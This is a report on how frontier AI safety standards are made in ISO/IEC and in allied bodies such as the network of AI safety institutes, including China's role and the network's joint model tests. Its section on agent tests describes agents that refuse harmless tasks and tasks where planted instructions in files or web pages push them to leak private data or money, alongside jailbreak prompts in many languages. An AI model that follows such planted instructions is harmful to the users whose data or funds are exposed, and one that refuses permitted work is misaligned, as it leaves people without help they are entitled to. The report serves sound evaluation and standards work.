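# Frontier AI safety standards in allied venues and in universal bodies

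## What is a frontier AI safety standard, and who can set one?

A frontier AI safety standard is a written, repeatable way of testing, managing or securing the most capable AI models. In many industries, such standards come from two organisations that any country can join, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Both have published AI standards, but few of these address the dangers of the most capable models. State AI safety institutes, national agencies and forums of AI companies do most of the work on standards for those dangers, and none of these bodies has China or a Chinese company as a member.

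Suppose a developer has trained a model and must decide, before release, whether it could help someone build a biological weapon. The developer first needs agreed terms. "Help" could mean repeating what a textbook contains or getting a novice past a step where novices normally fail, and if two developers use the word differently, nobody can compare their results. Then it needs a test method that specifies the tasks, the kind of tester, the number of attempts, and whether the tester faces the refusals that developers train into a model. To act on the result, the developer needs a threshold, a level fixed beforehand at which it holds the model back or adds safeguards. It also needs a management process that gives someone the authority to stop the launch. Finally, it has to secure the model's weights, the learned parameters that make up the model, because a thief who copies them can train the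 refusals away and run the model anywhere.

Companies already answer these questions in different ways. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Risk Tiers* says this variety leaves room for experiment but makes developers' risk estimates and safeguards hard to compare. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller safety frameworks by July 2026, but these sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority.

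### What counts as a standard

The formal definition of a standard is narrow. Electropedia's *standard* (2013), an entry in the IEC's online vocabulary, defines it as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that gives rules or guidelines for repeated use. Roberts and Ziosi (2025) used this definition when they interviewed 50 experts on AI standards for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, because looser definitions cover too many kinds of document to analyse together. The narrow definition suits a study of formal standards bodies, but using it to compare venues would prejudge the result, because it excludes almost everything that safety institutes and company forums publish.

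In the wider and more useful sense, a standard is a documented, repeatable way of doing, measuring or managing something, and it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. A de facto standard is a practice that most of an industry follows although no formal standards body has adopted it. Roberts and Ziosi themselves describe the guidance, benchmarks and technical reports of institutes and industry groups as "standards-like" documents that often work as standards in practice. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) cites a precedent from networking, where TCP/IP, the protocols that run the internet, outpaced OSI, a more rigid rival. It warns that corporate platforms will keep setting de facto standards for AI if formal bodies cannot work faster.

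"Frontier AI" has no settled definition. In its plainest sense, it means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, together with agents built on them that carry out multi-step tasks with little human help. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defined it as highly capable foundation models that could have sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report written largely by Chinese institutions with foreign contributors, also includes models at the frontier of a specialised field and sets no fixed threshold for computing power. A model trained only on biological data could therefore count as frontier AI under the Chinese-led definition but not under one that requires generality. The gap is smaller on method, because the same report calls for tests for dangerous capabilities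 before deployment, against thresholds set in advance.

### Five purposes

Fort's *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) sorts AI standards by purpose, using Christopher Thomas and Florian Ostmann's classification.

1. Foundational and terminology standards fix what words mean. ISO/IEC 22989 does this for AI in general. A frontier example would be a shared taxonomy of dangerous capabilities, which *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) wants experts to agree through a process like that of ISO or of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).
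2. Process and management standards say who does what, and in what order. ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI within an organisation, belongs here, and so would a common plan for responding to a frontier AI incident. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) applies the stages of ISO's risk management process to frontier models and finds that such use is still limited.
3. Measurement standards say how to obtain a result, for instance how to run the biological test so that two laboratories get the same answer. NIST's 2024 plan for AI standards listed shared testing practices among the topics that were both urgent and ready.
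4. Product testing and performance standards say which result is good enough. The threshold in the biological case is one.
5. Interface and networking standards let systems work together. The frontier example is a protocol through which agents from different companies exchange messages.

Fort merges measurement with product testing because the two overlap so much for frontier models. They are worth separating here because two governments could agree on how to measure a model's help to a weapon-maker but disagree about how much help is tolerable, which depends on how much risk they will accept. Weight security has no category of its own. ISO/IEC 27001 covers the management of information security in any organisation, while a rule on how strong an attacker the defences must withstand would be a performance standard. Other schemes include the four categories in *The Annual AI Governance Report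 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN agency for digital technologies.

A document can also fit one of these categories and still be too general to use. Roberts and Ziosi contrast AI with the shipping container, where a standard that gives dimensions and performance requirements is enough to build and test one. They argue that advanced AI needs a further layer of technical specifications beneath the standard, because formal bodies move too slowly to write down current test methods in detail. Their case study was fairness in language models, but their argument about detail seems to apply to weapons too. A standard that told the developer to "evaluate biological risk" would not specify any part of the test.

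### How a voluntary document gains force

Companies readily adopt interface standards because products that work together sell better. Safety standards lack that incentive because the developer pays for the test and accepts the delay, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Adoption therefore usually depends on outside pressure.

Law gives a standard its strongest force. The International Chamber of Commerce's *AI governance and standards* (2025) describes how governments refer to standards instead of writing technical requirements themselves. In the European Union, companies that follow the standards that the European bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing for the AI Act will be presumed to comply with it. The standards are formally voluntary, but a company that ignores them has to prove compliance some other way. Australia plans a more direct route. Its government announced on 10 November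 2026 that it would legislate safety and security duties for frontier AI companies through its own AI Standards, with a new regulator and penalties, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The government has yet to say which companies and models the duties will cover.

Buyers and insurers can apply pressure too. A government can make conformity a condition of procurement, a corporate customer can write it into a contract, and an insurer can refuse cover or charge more without it. In some industries a few dominant buyers have changed the conduct of all their suppliers by demanding certificates. Roberts and Ziosi doubt that this will work as well for AI, because customers for a general-purpose model are spread over every sector and few of them have much leverage over the developer. Certificates also go out of date quickly when the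 model keeps changing.

Trade rules favour the formal bodies. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade encourages members to base their regulations on international standards where these exist, and Roberts and Ziosi name ISO, the IEC and the ITU as the main bodies the WTO recognises. A company forum's documents would probably not have the same standing. But the agreement lets a country depart from an international standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim.

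Standards can also spread by imitation. Companies outside the European Union often follow its rules anyway, a pattern known as the Brussels effect, and in 2024 Fort conjectured that an "AISI effect" could spread the work of AI safety institutes in a similar way.

### Who sets them

A universal body is a standards organisation open to the national bodies of all states, and ISO/IEC is the main one for AI. ISO has 170 national standards bodies as members and the IEC brings together close to 170 countries, according to ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025). Fort counted 39 participating members in their joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42, in August 2024, and the ITU counted 48 in 2025. Each participating member has one vote.

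Allied venues are forums in which selected members, mostly the United States, its partners and their companies, develop safety practices. One is the network of AI safety institutes (AISIs), state bodies that study and test advanced AI. The institutes first met as a network in November 2024, and since December 2025 the group has called itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats collaboration among the institutes as one way to harmonise and standardise their model evaluations.

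National agencies also work independently. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department unit, evaluates advanced models. By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CNA, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*), after a presidential order told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not seek to mandate requirements but hopes to help establish practice that could later inform formal standards.

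Company forums are the fourth kind. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a non-profit through which they share safety information and fund research. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that SAFA would have no government oversight and might start by early 2027.

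A state can be missing from a venue for different reasons, which call for different remedies. Exclusion by rule means that a charter, a law or the nature of the body bars the state from joining. China, for example, cannot join a unit of the US Commerce Department. Exclusion by invitation means that the founders chose not to ask the state. A list of members cannot show whether the founders passed over a state or the state declined. China attended the Seoul AI summit of May 2024, where the United States and its partners proposed the institute network, but it is not among the eleven original signatories of the resulting declaration, and either reason could explain its absence.

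Practical barriers can keep out a state that is entitled to take part. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable in standards work. Others said that richer countries send far larger delegations to SC 42, while members from the Global South often abstain. Most ISO and IEC standards are also behind a paywall. These obstacles affect poorer states much more than they affect China, which has the money and the experts, so a full membership list can overstate how many countries shape the text.

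### Five criteria

Fort compares venues by responsiveness, legitimacy and expertise. Frontier safety needs two more criteria: security, because some of the content is dangerous to publish, and uptake, because a trusted document may still go unused.

Speed is how soon a method is published after testers need it, and how soon it is revised after that. Roberts and Ziosi report that ISO standards take 18 to 36 months to develop. Committees typically revise them every five years, though they may start sooner. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) calls this too slow for advanced AI and looks to the safety institutes for thresholds and test methods.

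A document has technical depth if it is specific enough for two laboratories to run the same test from it. That depends partly on whether its drafters have worked directly with the models.

Security is the venue's ability to do the work without leaking anything harmful. Someone who reads a detailed biological test can learn which steps are hard and which questions are worth asking. This is an information hazard, a risk of harm from spreading true information. A description of how a company guards its model weights poses a similar problem.

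Legitimacy depends on whether the people and states affected by a standard helped make it and accept the process as fair. Fort also includes protection against capture by industry in legitimacy. This criterion matters most when a small group wants others to adopt its rules. For example, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all wanted the United States to set the terms for a body with international reach.

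Uptake is whether developers follow the standard, and a legitimate standard can still have low uptake. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees thought well of the formal bodies' procedures and reputation but said few organisations had adopted their AI standards, with ISO/IEC 42001 as an exception. One cause was competition from documents written by institutes and industry groups, which work more closely with the developers. The interviewees also said that OpenAI was largely absent from formal standards-making.

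## How does ISO/IEC make an AI standard, and what part does China play?

If a government wanted the biological test described above to become an international standard, its national standards body could propose it to SC 42, ISO/IEC's subcommittee on AI. A company such as OpenAI could not propose it directly and would have to persuade a national body, or one of the partner organisations that may propose work but have no vote.

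The next steps follow new rules in the *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026), which replaces several older rulebooks, including the supplement for JTC 1, the joint information technology committee to which SC 42 belongs. ISO (2026) told its members in May that the new edition would take effect on 5 October.

### From proposal to published standard

National bodies join a committee either as participating members (P-members), which must vote on its formal ballots, or as observers (O-members), which receive its documents and can comment. Every national body may vote on enquiry drafts and final drafts, even if it is not on the committee.

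| Stage | Document | Condition for moving on | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary (optional) | Preliminary work item | Approval as a new project | 24 months at most |
| Proposal | New work item proposal | Two-thirds of P-members voting, plus experts from at least five of those in favour | 12-week ballot, or 8 weeks if shortened |
| Preparatory | Working draft | Consensus in the working group | Target date set by the committee |
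| Committee | Committee draft | Consensus among P-members, as judged by the chair | 8 to 16 weeks for comments on each draft |
| Enquiry | Enquiry draft | Two-thirds of P-member votes in favour, and no more than one-quarter of all votes against | 12-week ballot |
| Approval | Final draft | Same thresholds as for the enquiry draft | 6-week ballot |
| Publication | International Standard | Correction of errors | 6 weeks |
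| Review | Published standard | Committee decision to confirm, revise, amend or withdraw | Within five years for a first edition |

The proposer of the biological test would nominate a project leader and supply a first draft, or at least an outline. Winning two-thirds of the votes might be easier than finding five countries with suitable experts, because few states have people who have tested frontier models for this danger. If very few members have the expertise, the committee can ask the technical management board above it to accept fewer than five countries.

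A working group then writes the text. P-members appoint most of its experts, who act in a personal capacity and do not officially represent their countries. When the experts agree on a working draft, it goes to the whole committee, which has to respond to every comment it receives. The chair can skip this committee stage if the experts already agree and the text is good enough.

All national bodies vote on the enquiry draft. If it passes and needs no technical changes, it goes straight to publication. If it passes but needs changes, the committee can revise it and send out a final draft. Nobody may alter the technical content after that.

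Ballots take up a fairly small part of the schedule. At their default lengths, one proposal ballot, one round of comments, one enquiry ballot and one final ballot total 38 weeks. A project has 36 months to reach the approval stage, with one possible extension of up to 12 months, and faces automatic cancellation if it misses the limit. Most of a three-year project therefore goes on writing the text, settling disagreements and preparing documents. Time that laboratories spend cross-checking a method does not count towards the limit, which would help with the biological test.

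Each revision is a new project with its own drafts and ballots. This process works better for a list of definitions than for a test that may be too easy for the next generation of models. If a standard needs frequent changes, the committee can ask for a maintenance agency or keep the standard as a database.

Committees also publish documents that rank below an International Standard. A Technical Specification is meant for subjects still developing, and it needs approval from two-thirds of the P-members voting but no enquiry ballot. A Technical Report gives information without requirements and needs only a simple majority. Countries that count the "standards" they have led may include both.

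### Why no single state has a veto

ISO/IEC define consensus as general agreement, without "sustained opposition" on substantive issues from any significant group with a stake in the outcome. The process must also try to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. A note adds that consensus "need not imply unanimity". The committee's leaders decide whether an objection has enough backing to count as sustained opposition. If it does, they must try in good faith to resolve it. If they fail, they can still go ahead, and the objectors can appeal.

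Fixed thresholds replace this judgement at the enquiry and final ballots. At least two-thirds of the P-members voting must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes can be negative. Suppose 36 P-members vote on an enquiry draft, with no abstentions and no votes from other national bodies. Nine negative votes would be exactly a quarter, so ten would block the draft, even though the remaining 26 votes in favour would exceed the 24 needed for two-thirds. To block the draft, China would need nine other countries to vote against it too, as would the United States.

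The number of negative votes needed to block a draft depends on how many votes are counted. Abstentions do not count, and neither do negative votes without technical reasons. If eight of the 36 abstained, eight negatives out of 28 would be enough to block the draft. Votes from outside the P-membership also count towards the one-quarter limit. If four O-members voted in favour alongside the original 36, ten negatives out of 40 would no longer block the draft. If all 48 P-members that the ITU counted in SC 42 in 2025 voted, and nobody else did, blocking it would take 13 negatives.

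### How a state can shape a text before the vote

A state with few allies can still influence a standard heavily through comments. It can send detailed objections to each draft, and the committee has to answer them. If two P-members disagree with how the secretariat or chair wants to proceed, the draft must go to a meeting. If a meeting on a committee draft ends without agreement, another draft follows. Since late projects face cancellation, a few persistent countries could perhaps block a text through delay even if they could not vote it down. The main protection against this is the chair's power to record their opposition and proceed.

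Drafting posts matter too. The proposer's first draft is likely to set the document's structure, and the proposer also nominates the project leader, who edits the text unless the committee appoints a separate editor. The editor has to follow the group's instructions but still has choices to make when turning a loosely worded decision into precise language.

Each working group has a convenor, who arranges its meetings and reports to the committee. Convenors serve terms of up to three years and can be reappointed without limit. Like project leaders, editors and committee chairs, they must act in "a purely international capacity", setting aside their country's position. Whether they have done so seems hard to check when they make a close judgement about wording.

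The number of experts a country sends can also matter more in a working group than in a ballot. Each country has one vote in a ballot, but working groups operate by consensus, and a country with many experts can follow more projects and speak in more discussions. To reduce this advantage, a committee can limit how many experts each member appoints.

A state that dislikes a draft can propose a rival. ISO/IEC allow competing Technical Specifications with different technical solutions, provided they do not conflict with an existing International Standard. The rival still needs the usual support from other members. If it gets that support, users may have two incompatible documents, which would defeat much of the purpose of standardizing a safety test.

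### What SC 42 has produced

SC 42 was created in 2017. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) runs its secretariat, and Wael Diab is its chair until the end of 2027, according to ISO's committee page. The page lists 58 SC 42 standards that contribute to the UN's development goals, though this may not be the committee's full output. It also lists 25 outside organisations with the highest liaison status, which lets them propose work and send experts. They include the OECD, UNESCO, the European Commission and MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. The Frontier Model Forum and the network of safety institutes are not on the list, so their work would have to reach SC 42 by another route, such as a national delegation.

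The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers AI management, including who is responsible and how an organisation assesses risk. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on the risk management process. The ISO/IEC 42119 series covers testing AI systems, and one part, 42119-8, covers generative models that answer text prompts. A developer could use all of these when preparing the biological test, but it would still have to decide which tasks to set and how much help to a weapon-maker is too much.

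*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* found in 2024 that standards bodies had concentrated on common terms and AI in general, and had written little specifically for frontier safety. This is still true of SC 42's best-known documents, none of which sets out a test for dangerous capabilities. The one whose title comes nearest to loss of control is ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 Technical Specification on the controllability of automated AI systems. It covers how control passes between a system and its operator, a narrower problem than a capable model that resists or evades control. Securing model weights falls more naturally to SC 27, the information security subcommittee, which exchanges documents with SC 42.

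### China's work in the committee

China is a member of ISO through the Standardization Administration of China (SAC). SAC has a domestic committee, SAC/TC28/SC42, that mirrors SC 42. The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) runs the committee's secretariat. Much of the detailed evidence on the committee comes from SESEC, a European standards expert's office in China that attends some of its meetings. SESEC's *Report on SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025) reports that the mirror committee had 602 companies and 106 experts registered with SC 42, after recruiting 23 in 2024.

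China has been involved since the beginning, and SC 42 held its first meeting in Beijing in April 2018. By the end of 2025, Chinese experts convened two of its working groups, one on data and one on the computational side of AI, according to SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025). They had led six published SC 42 documents and were leading five more.

In November 2025 China also hosted a meeting of the parent committee, JTC 1, in Chengdu. SESEC's *China Hosted Second Plenary Meeting of ISO/IEC JTC1 in 2025* reports that China sent 29 of the more than 100 delegates. China won a new group on neuromorphic computing, which uses hardware modelled on the brain, with a Chinese convenor. Members also re-elected Chinese convenors for groups on smart cities and drones, and approved a Chinese-led revision of a smart city standard. None of these gains concerned frontier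 AI safety. SESEC took its account from a Chinese social media post that listed the delegation's successes, so it covers little of what other countries gained or what China failed to get.

The mirror committee openly wants more influence. In July 2025 its group for international work said it aimed to "drive conversion of Chinese standards into international standards", submit more proposals to SC 42, and take leading roles in standards for AI governance, trustworthiness and data. SESEC reported that the committee would also push for international adoption of its AI benchmarks, including frameworks for evaluating artificial general intelligence.

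Some of this work could eventually bring SC 42 closer to frontier safety. China's mirror committee is drafting national guidance on how to evaluate the alignment of large language models, roughly how well their behaviour matches what people intend. If China proposed an international version, other members would have to decide whether they wanted SC 42 to standardise alignment evaluation at all.

However, most of China's effort goes into standards for its own market. SESEC reported that by December 2025 the country planned a system of 344 national and sector standards for AI, compared with 11 published or pending documents it had led in SC 42. Officials also described a shift towards a "closed-loop" industry, in which Chinese organisations would supply the chips, the models and the methods for evaluating them. China could export those methods through ISO/IEC, but it evidently does not need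 international agreement to use them at home.

### Has China led 78 international AI standards?

In November 2026 China's State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) claimed a much larger role. The state-run newspaper Global Times reported that China had "spearheaded" 78 international AI standards. SAMR counted 29 as foundational, on subjects such as data governance and security. The other 49 covered particular sectors, including smart cities and manufacturing, and came from work by 15 technical standards bodies that SAMR coordinated.

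Global Times did not list the 78 or explain what it counted as leading one. In ISO/IEC, leading could mean that China proposed the project, supplied its project leader or editor, or ran the working group. Each of these gives a country influence over the text. But a Chinese-led International Standard must still pass the same ballots as any other, and in a committee the size of SC 42 it needs experts from at least four other P-members unless the management board grants an exception.

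SC 42 probably accounts for a small part of the total. The 11 documents that SESEC listed in December 2025 would make up 14 per cent of the 78 if SAMR counted all of them. China may have started more in the next eleven months, but it would have needed 28 more in SC 42 to reach half the total. Most of the sector standards probably came from other committees, since JTC 1 has a separate working group for smart cities and other ISO and IEC committees deal with manufacturing.

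Only two of the six published documents are full International Standards, one on data quality for machine learning and one on knowledge engineering, which organises knowledge so that computers can use it. Two are Technical Specifications, including the one on controllability, and two are Technical Reports, which contain no requirements. One of the five pending projects is a new version of an earlier China-led document on measuring the performance of AI classifiers.

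SAMR also mentioned guidance on the risks of generative AI, which it called the world's first international standards proposal on governing that technology. This appears to be ISO/IEC TS 25568, one of the five pending documents on SESEC's list. As examples of the risks, SAMR gave deepfakes and model "poisoning", in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. Guidance on these would not necessarily help a developer test for weapons capabilities or loss of control.

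The figure of 78 is therefore weak evidence that China controls international AI standards, and weaker evidence that it controls frontier safety. The figure does fit with official targets. Guidelines from China's industry ministry called for the country to take part in at least 20 international AI standards by 2026. Such targets reward people for starting and counting projects, whether or not anyone uses the results.

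### Does China manipulate standards bodies?

Critics in Washington have accused China of manipulating standards bodies. They say the Chinese government directs companies and experts to support Chinese proposals regardless of technical merit, and pushes weak proposals to raise its influence. Matt Sheehan and Jacob Feldgoise disputed parts of this account in a 2023 study for the Carnegie Endowment, *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards*.

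*The Role of AI Safety Institutes* notes, following an earlier study, that most of the main standards bodies are "industry-led and consensus-driven". A government can tell its delegates what to propose, but it also has to persuade companies and experts from other countries. Drawing on the same study, the paper criticises the ITU, where loose procedures had let through low-quality or politically motivated proposals and some large American companies had stopped taking part. The study judged ISO/IEC more promising for AI. The accusation of manipulation may therefore fit some venues much better than others, and evidence from the ITU doesn't automatically apply to SC 42, the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI.

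There is state direction behind China's work in SC 42. A ministry sets targets, a national committee coordinates hundreds of companies, and its officials announce in advance that they want Chinese standards adopted abroad. But trying to get national standards adopted internationally is normal in standards work. To show manipulation, critics would need evidence that China had got round the rules or pushed through texts that failed on technical grounds.

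The published record of SC 42 shows little sign of political manipulation by China. The documents China has led mostly concern data quality, classifier performance and computing hardware, where commercial advantage seems a more obvious motive than political control. China's two convenorships give it some influence over drafts, but the United States has a stronger position because it holds the secretariat, which nominates the chair, and the chair decides when the committee has reached consensus. Holding important posts does not prove that either country manipulates the process.

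Other countries also challenge Chinese officeholders. At the Chengdu meeting, Japan, the United States and the United Kingdom questioned the scope of SC 43, the subcommittee on brain-computer interfaces, which has a Chinese chair. A special group was then set up to clarify what the subcommittee should cover. The scope may have been too wide, or the boundaries of a new field may simply have been unclear. Either way, the other members could object through the ordinary procedure and get an answer.

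China's influence over texts it did not lead is harder to measure. Over 100 experts can propose many small changes, and the published standard does not show which requirements were deleted. SC 42's working documents are available only to people with an account, so most outsiders cannot check who asked for a change or why the group accepted it. A fair test of the charge would need to use those drafts and comments to compare China's requests with those of other large delegations in the same projects.

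## What has the network of AI safety institutes produced?

Nine countries and the European Union have been working through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) on how to test advanced models so that different teams get comparable results. Their work is narrower than that of SC 42, which writes standards for AI in general. The Network's main public output is three joint tests, a short list of principles and one guidance document.

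### A network without binding votes

The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) records the agreement behind the Network. At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, leaders of ten countries and the European Union affirmed the importance of coordinating work on AI safety. According to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, the statement set no specific goals or mechanisms and suggested only that the institutes might coordinate research, share resources, develop best practices and exchange or jointly build model evaluations.

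Technical staff from the network's ten members first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The membership had changed since Seoul, where Germany and Italy signed but neither is on this list. In September 2024 the US government announced that Kenya would be the final member for the time being.

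The Network has no binding votes, so agreeing commits its members to little. An institute can join one exercise and skip the next, and no government has to change its rules because the others have agreed on a method.

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, alongside the NeurIPS machine learning conference, and dropped "safety" from the Network's name. The United Kingdom became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the new name to the Network's evolving priorities and the pace of AI development. American politics probably mattered too. The Trump administration had already removed "safety" from the US institute's name, as FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* recounts, and the Network's old name no longer matched that of its American member.

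The members also have different reasons for taking part. British ministers talk about public trust and adoption. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that CAISI takes part to advance practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". That aim makes it hard to imagine the United States inviting China.

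### Three joint tests

| Exercise | First published | What the teams tested | Who took part | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B on three public benchmarks | United States, United Kingdom and Singapore, with input from other members | Yes |
| Multilingual | February 2025 | Safeguards of Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages | Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and United Kingdom | Not listed |
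| Agents | July 2025 | Data leakage, fraud and cybersecurity | The same nine members | Not listed |

The pilot was a rehearsal to find out whether three institutes could run the same test and get the same answer. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) explains that the members knew at least two of the benchmarks were probably too easy to distinguish between good models. All three teams tested Meta's openly available Llama model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes questions the passage doesn't answer. The American team also ran a benchmark in fourteen languages, on which the model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili.

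The multilingual exercise moved from testing ability to testing safeguards. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about violent crime, non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its rules. Human annotators judged 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, but for privacy they were weaker in English than in other languages. They were weakest against jailbreaking, where only about half of the answers in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili were acceptable for at least one model. These figures are rough, since they come from a single run per language and most languages had few annotators.

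The agent exercise was the largest. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on two strands. In the strand on leakage and fraud, led by Singapore, two models were given 156 tasks in each of nine languages to carry out with simulated tools. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were harmless, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained an instruction to send away private data or money. A third kind was harmless but easy to mishandle, such as posting a batch of messages when one of them contained a password.

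The larger model passed about 46 per cent of these tasks on average and the smaller one about 23 per cent. These rates reflect competence as well as safety, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or, on some harmless tasks, could not work the tools. Such breakdowns were common, so the failure rates overstate how often agents behaved dangerously. France's team concluded that evaluators should report each kind of task separately.

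The United Kingdom led the cybersecurity strand. British, Australian and EU teams tested two open models, labelled E and F, on the 40 professional-level hacking tasks in Cybench and the 79 generally easier ones in Intercode. They changed one setting at a time to see which settings affected the score. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped to analyse the results.

The United States did not take part in either of the later exercises, but it had not left the Network. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists it among the attendees of the members' meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, when the agent results came out, and the cyber teams used a version of Cybench that CAISI had built. The change of administration in January 2025 may not fully explain its absence. The department's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) dates the multilingual exercise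 to 10 February, so much of the work had probably begun before the new president took office.

### Why teams got different scores for the same model

Some differences in scores came from software. On GSM8K, Singapore first scored Llama at 89.9 per cent and the Americans scored it at 96.4, although both teams had shown the model the same eight worked examples. The institutes exchanged code, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to how each program picked the final answer out of the model's text and to limits on how much the model could write. After the fix, Singapore's score rose to 96.2, leaving the three teams within two points of each other.

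The gap on SQuAD2.0 had a different cause. The American team scored 82.7 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, while Singapore scored 77.5 and the United Kingdom 73.3. The Americans had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent more time improving the instructions. The teams had put different amounts of effort into getting the best performance out of the model, which evaluators call elicitation, and none had made a mistake. Such differences matter when a score triggers a decision. If a developer had to add safeguards to any model that scored 80 or more on a test of dangerous knowledge, scores like these would require safeguards under the American test but not under the British one.

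Temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, affected some models more than others. In the cyber strand, Model E solved fewer puzzles at high temperatures, while Model F's results hardly changed, possibly because other settings already limited its choices. When South Korea varied the temperature for one of the models in the leakage and fraud tests, it found no significant difference. A standard that fixed one temperature for every model could therefore put some at a disadvantage. Seah and colleagues suggest trying a few settings on a handful of tasks first.

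Model E used its full budget of 2.5 million tokens, the small chunks of text that models process, in about 81 per cent of its failed attempts at Cybench, but doubling the budget produced almost no extra successes. Model F often stopped without solving the task. The researchers warned that more capable models might benefit more from a larger budget, so the finding is a poor basis for a fixed limit.

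Language affected both how well the tests worked and what their results meant. The agents sometimes resisted malicious instructions better in Farsi than in English. Canada's team, which examined those runs, thought this was because the models were worse at following instructions in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved. Translation also caused problems. For the multilingual exercise, Canada translated the Cantonese prompts for Hong Kong but judged the answers in the context of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some prompts meant to test malicious use no longer did so.

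Automated graders were another source of error. Having people read thousands of answers is slow, so evaluators often use another language model to grade them. In the multilingual exercise, this model disagreed with the human annotators on more than 5 per cent of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9 per cent in Japanese. It tended to accept answers that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information. In the tests of agents, the two automated graders disagreed with people on 15 to 41 per cent of tasks, depending on the grader and the language. When an agent was told to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, they classified the request as harmless.

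The graders were usually too lenient, though in Mandarin both graders were stricter than the human annotators. Leniency is the more worrying error in a safety test because it makes a model look safer than it is. The annotators' judgments were also an imperfect standard, since they disagreed about, for example, whether an agent could properly send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the name.

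### From eight principles to a guidance document

In February 2026 the Network published what its members had agreed since San Diego. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* contains eight points, which follow fairly directly from the problems in the joint tests. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it, and describe their methods fully enough for others to repeat the work. They should decide whether to measure a model's best or ordinary performance, and set up the test accordingly. They should check the quality of their results, for instance by reading transcripts, and give estimates of uncertainty. Reports should describe each evaluation separately and present the main findings so that non-specialists can follow them. Evaluators should also consider different languages and cultures.

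Few people would object to any of this, and the harder matters went into a list of five open questions:

- Should every evaluation rest on a "risk model", an account of how the measured ability could lead to harm?
- What should evaluators do first when money and time are short?
- Which information should they share, and which should they withhold?
- How flexible should report templates be?
- How should they test whole AI systems, as opposed to the models inside them?

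The members met again in July 2026, in Seoul, alongside the International Conference on Machine Learning. By then three institutes had each published answers to some of the questions, and UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises those answers. Singapore wrote about testing whole systems. France recommended identifying the decision a test will inform and starting with light tests that show whether deeper ones are worthwhile. Canada argued for as much openness as possible, except for details such as datasets on chemical, biological or cyber threats. Each paper came from a single institute, and none addressed risk models or report templates.

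The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance document, *Best Practice*, at the time of the Seoul meeting. It covers existing automated tests and is written for third-party evaluators, the organisations that test models for governments and businesses.

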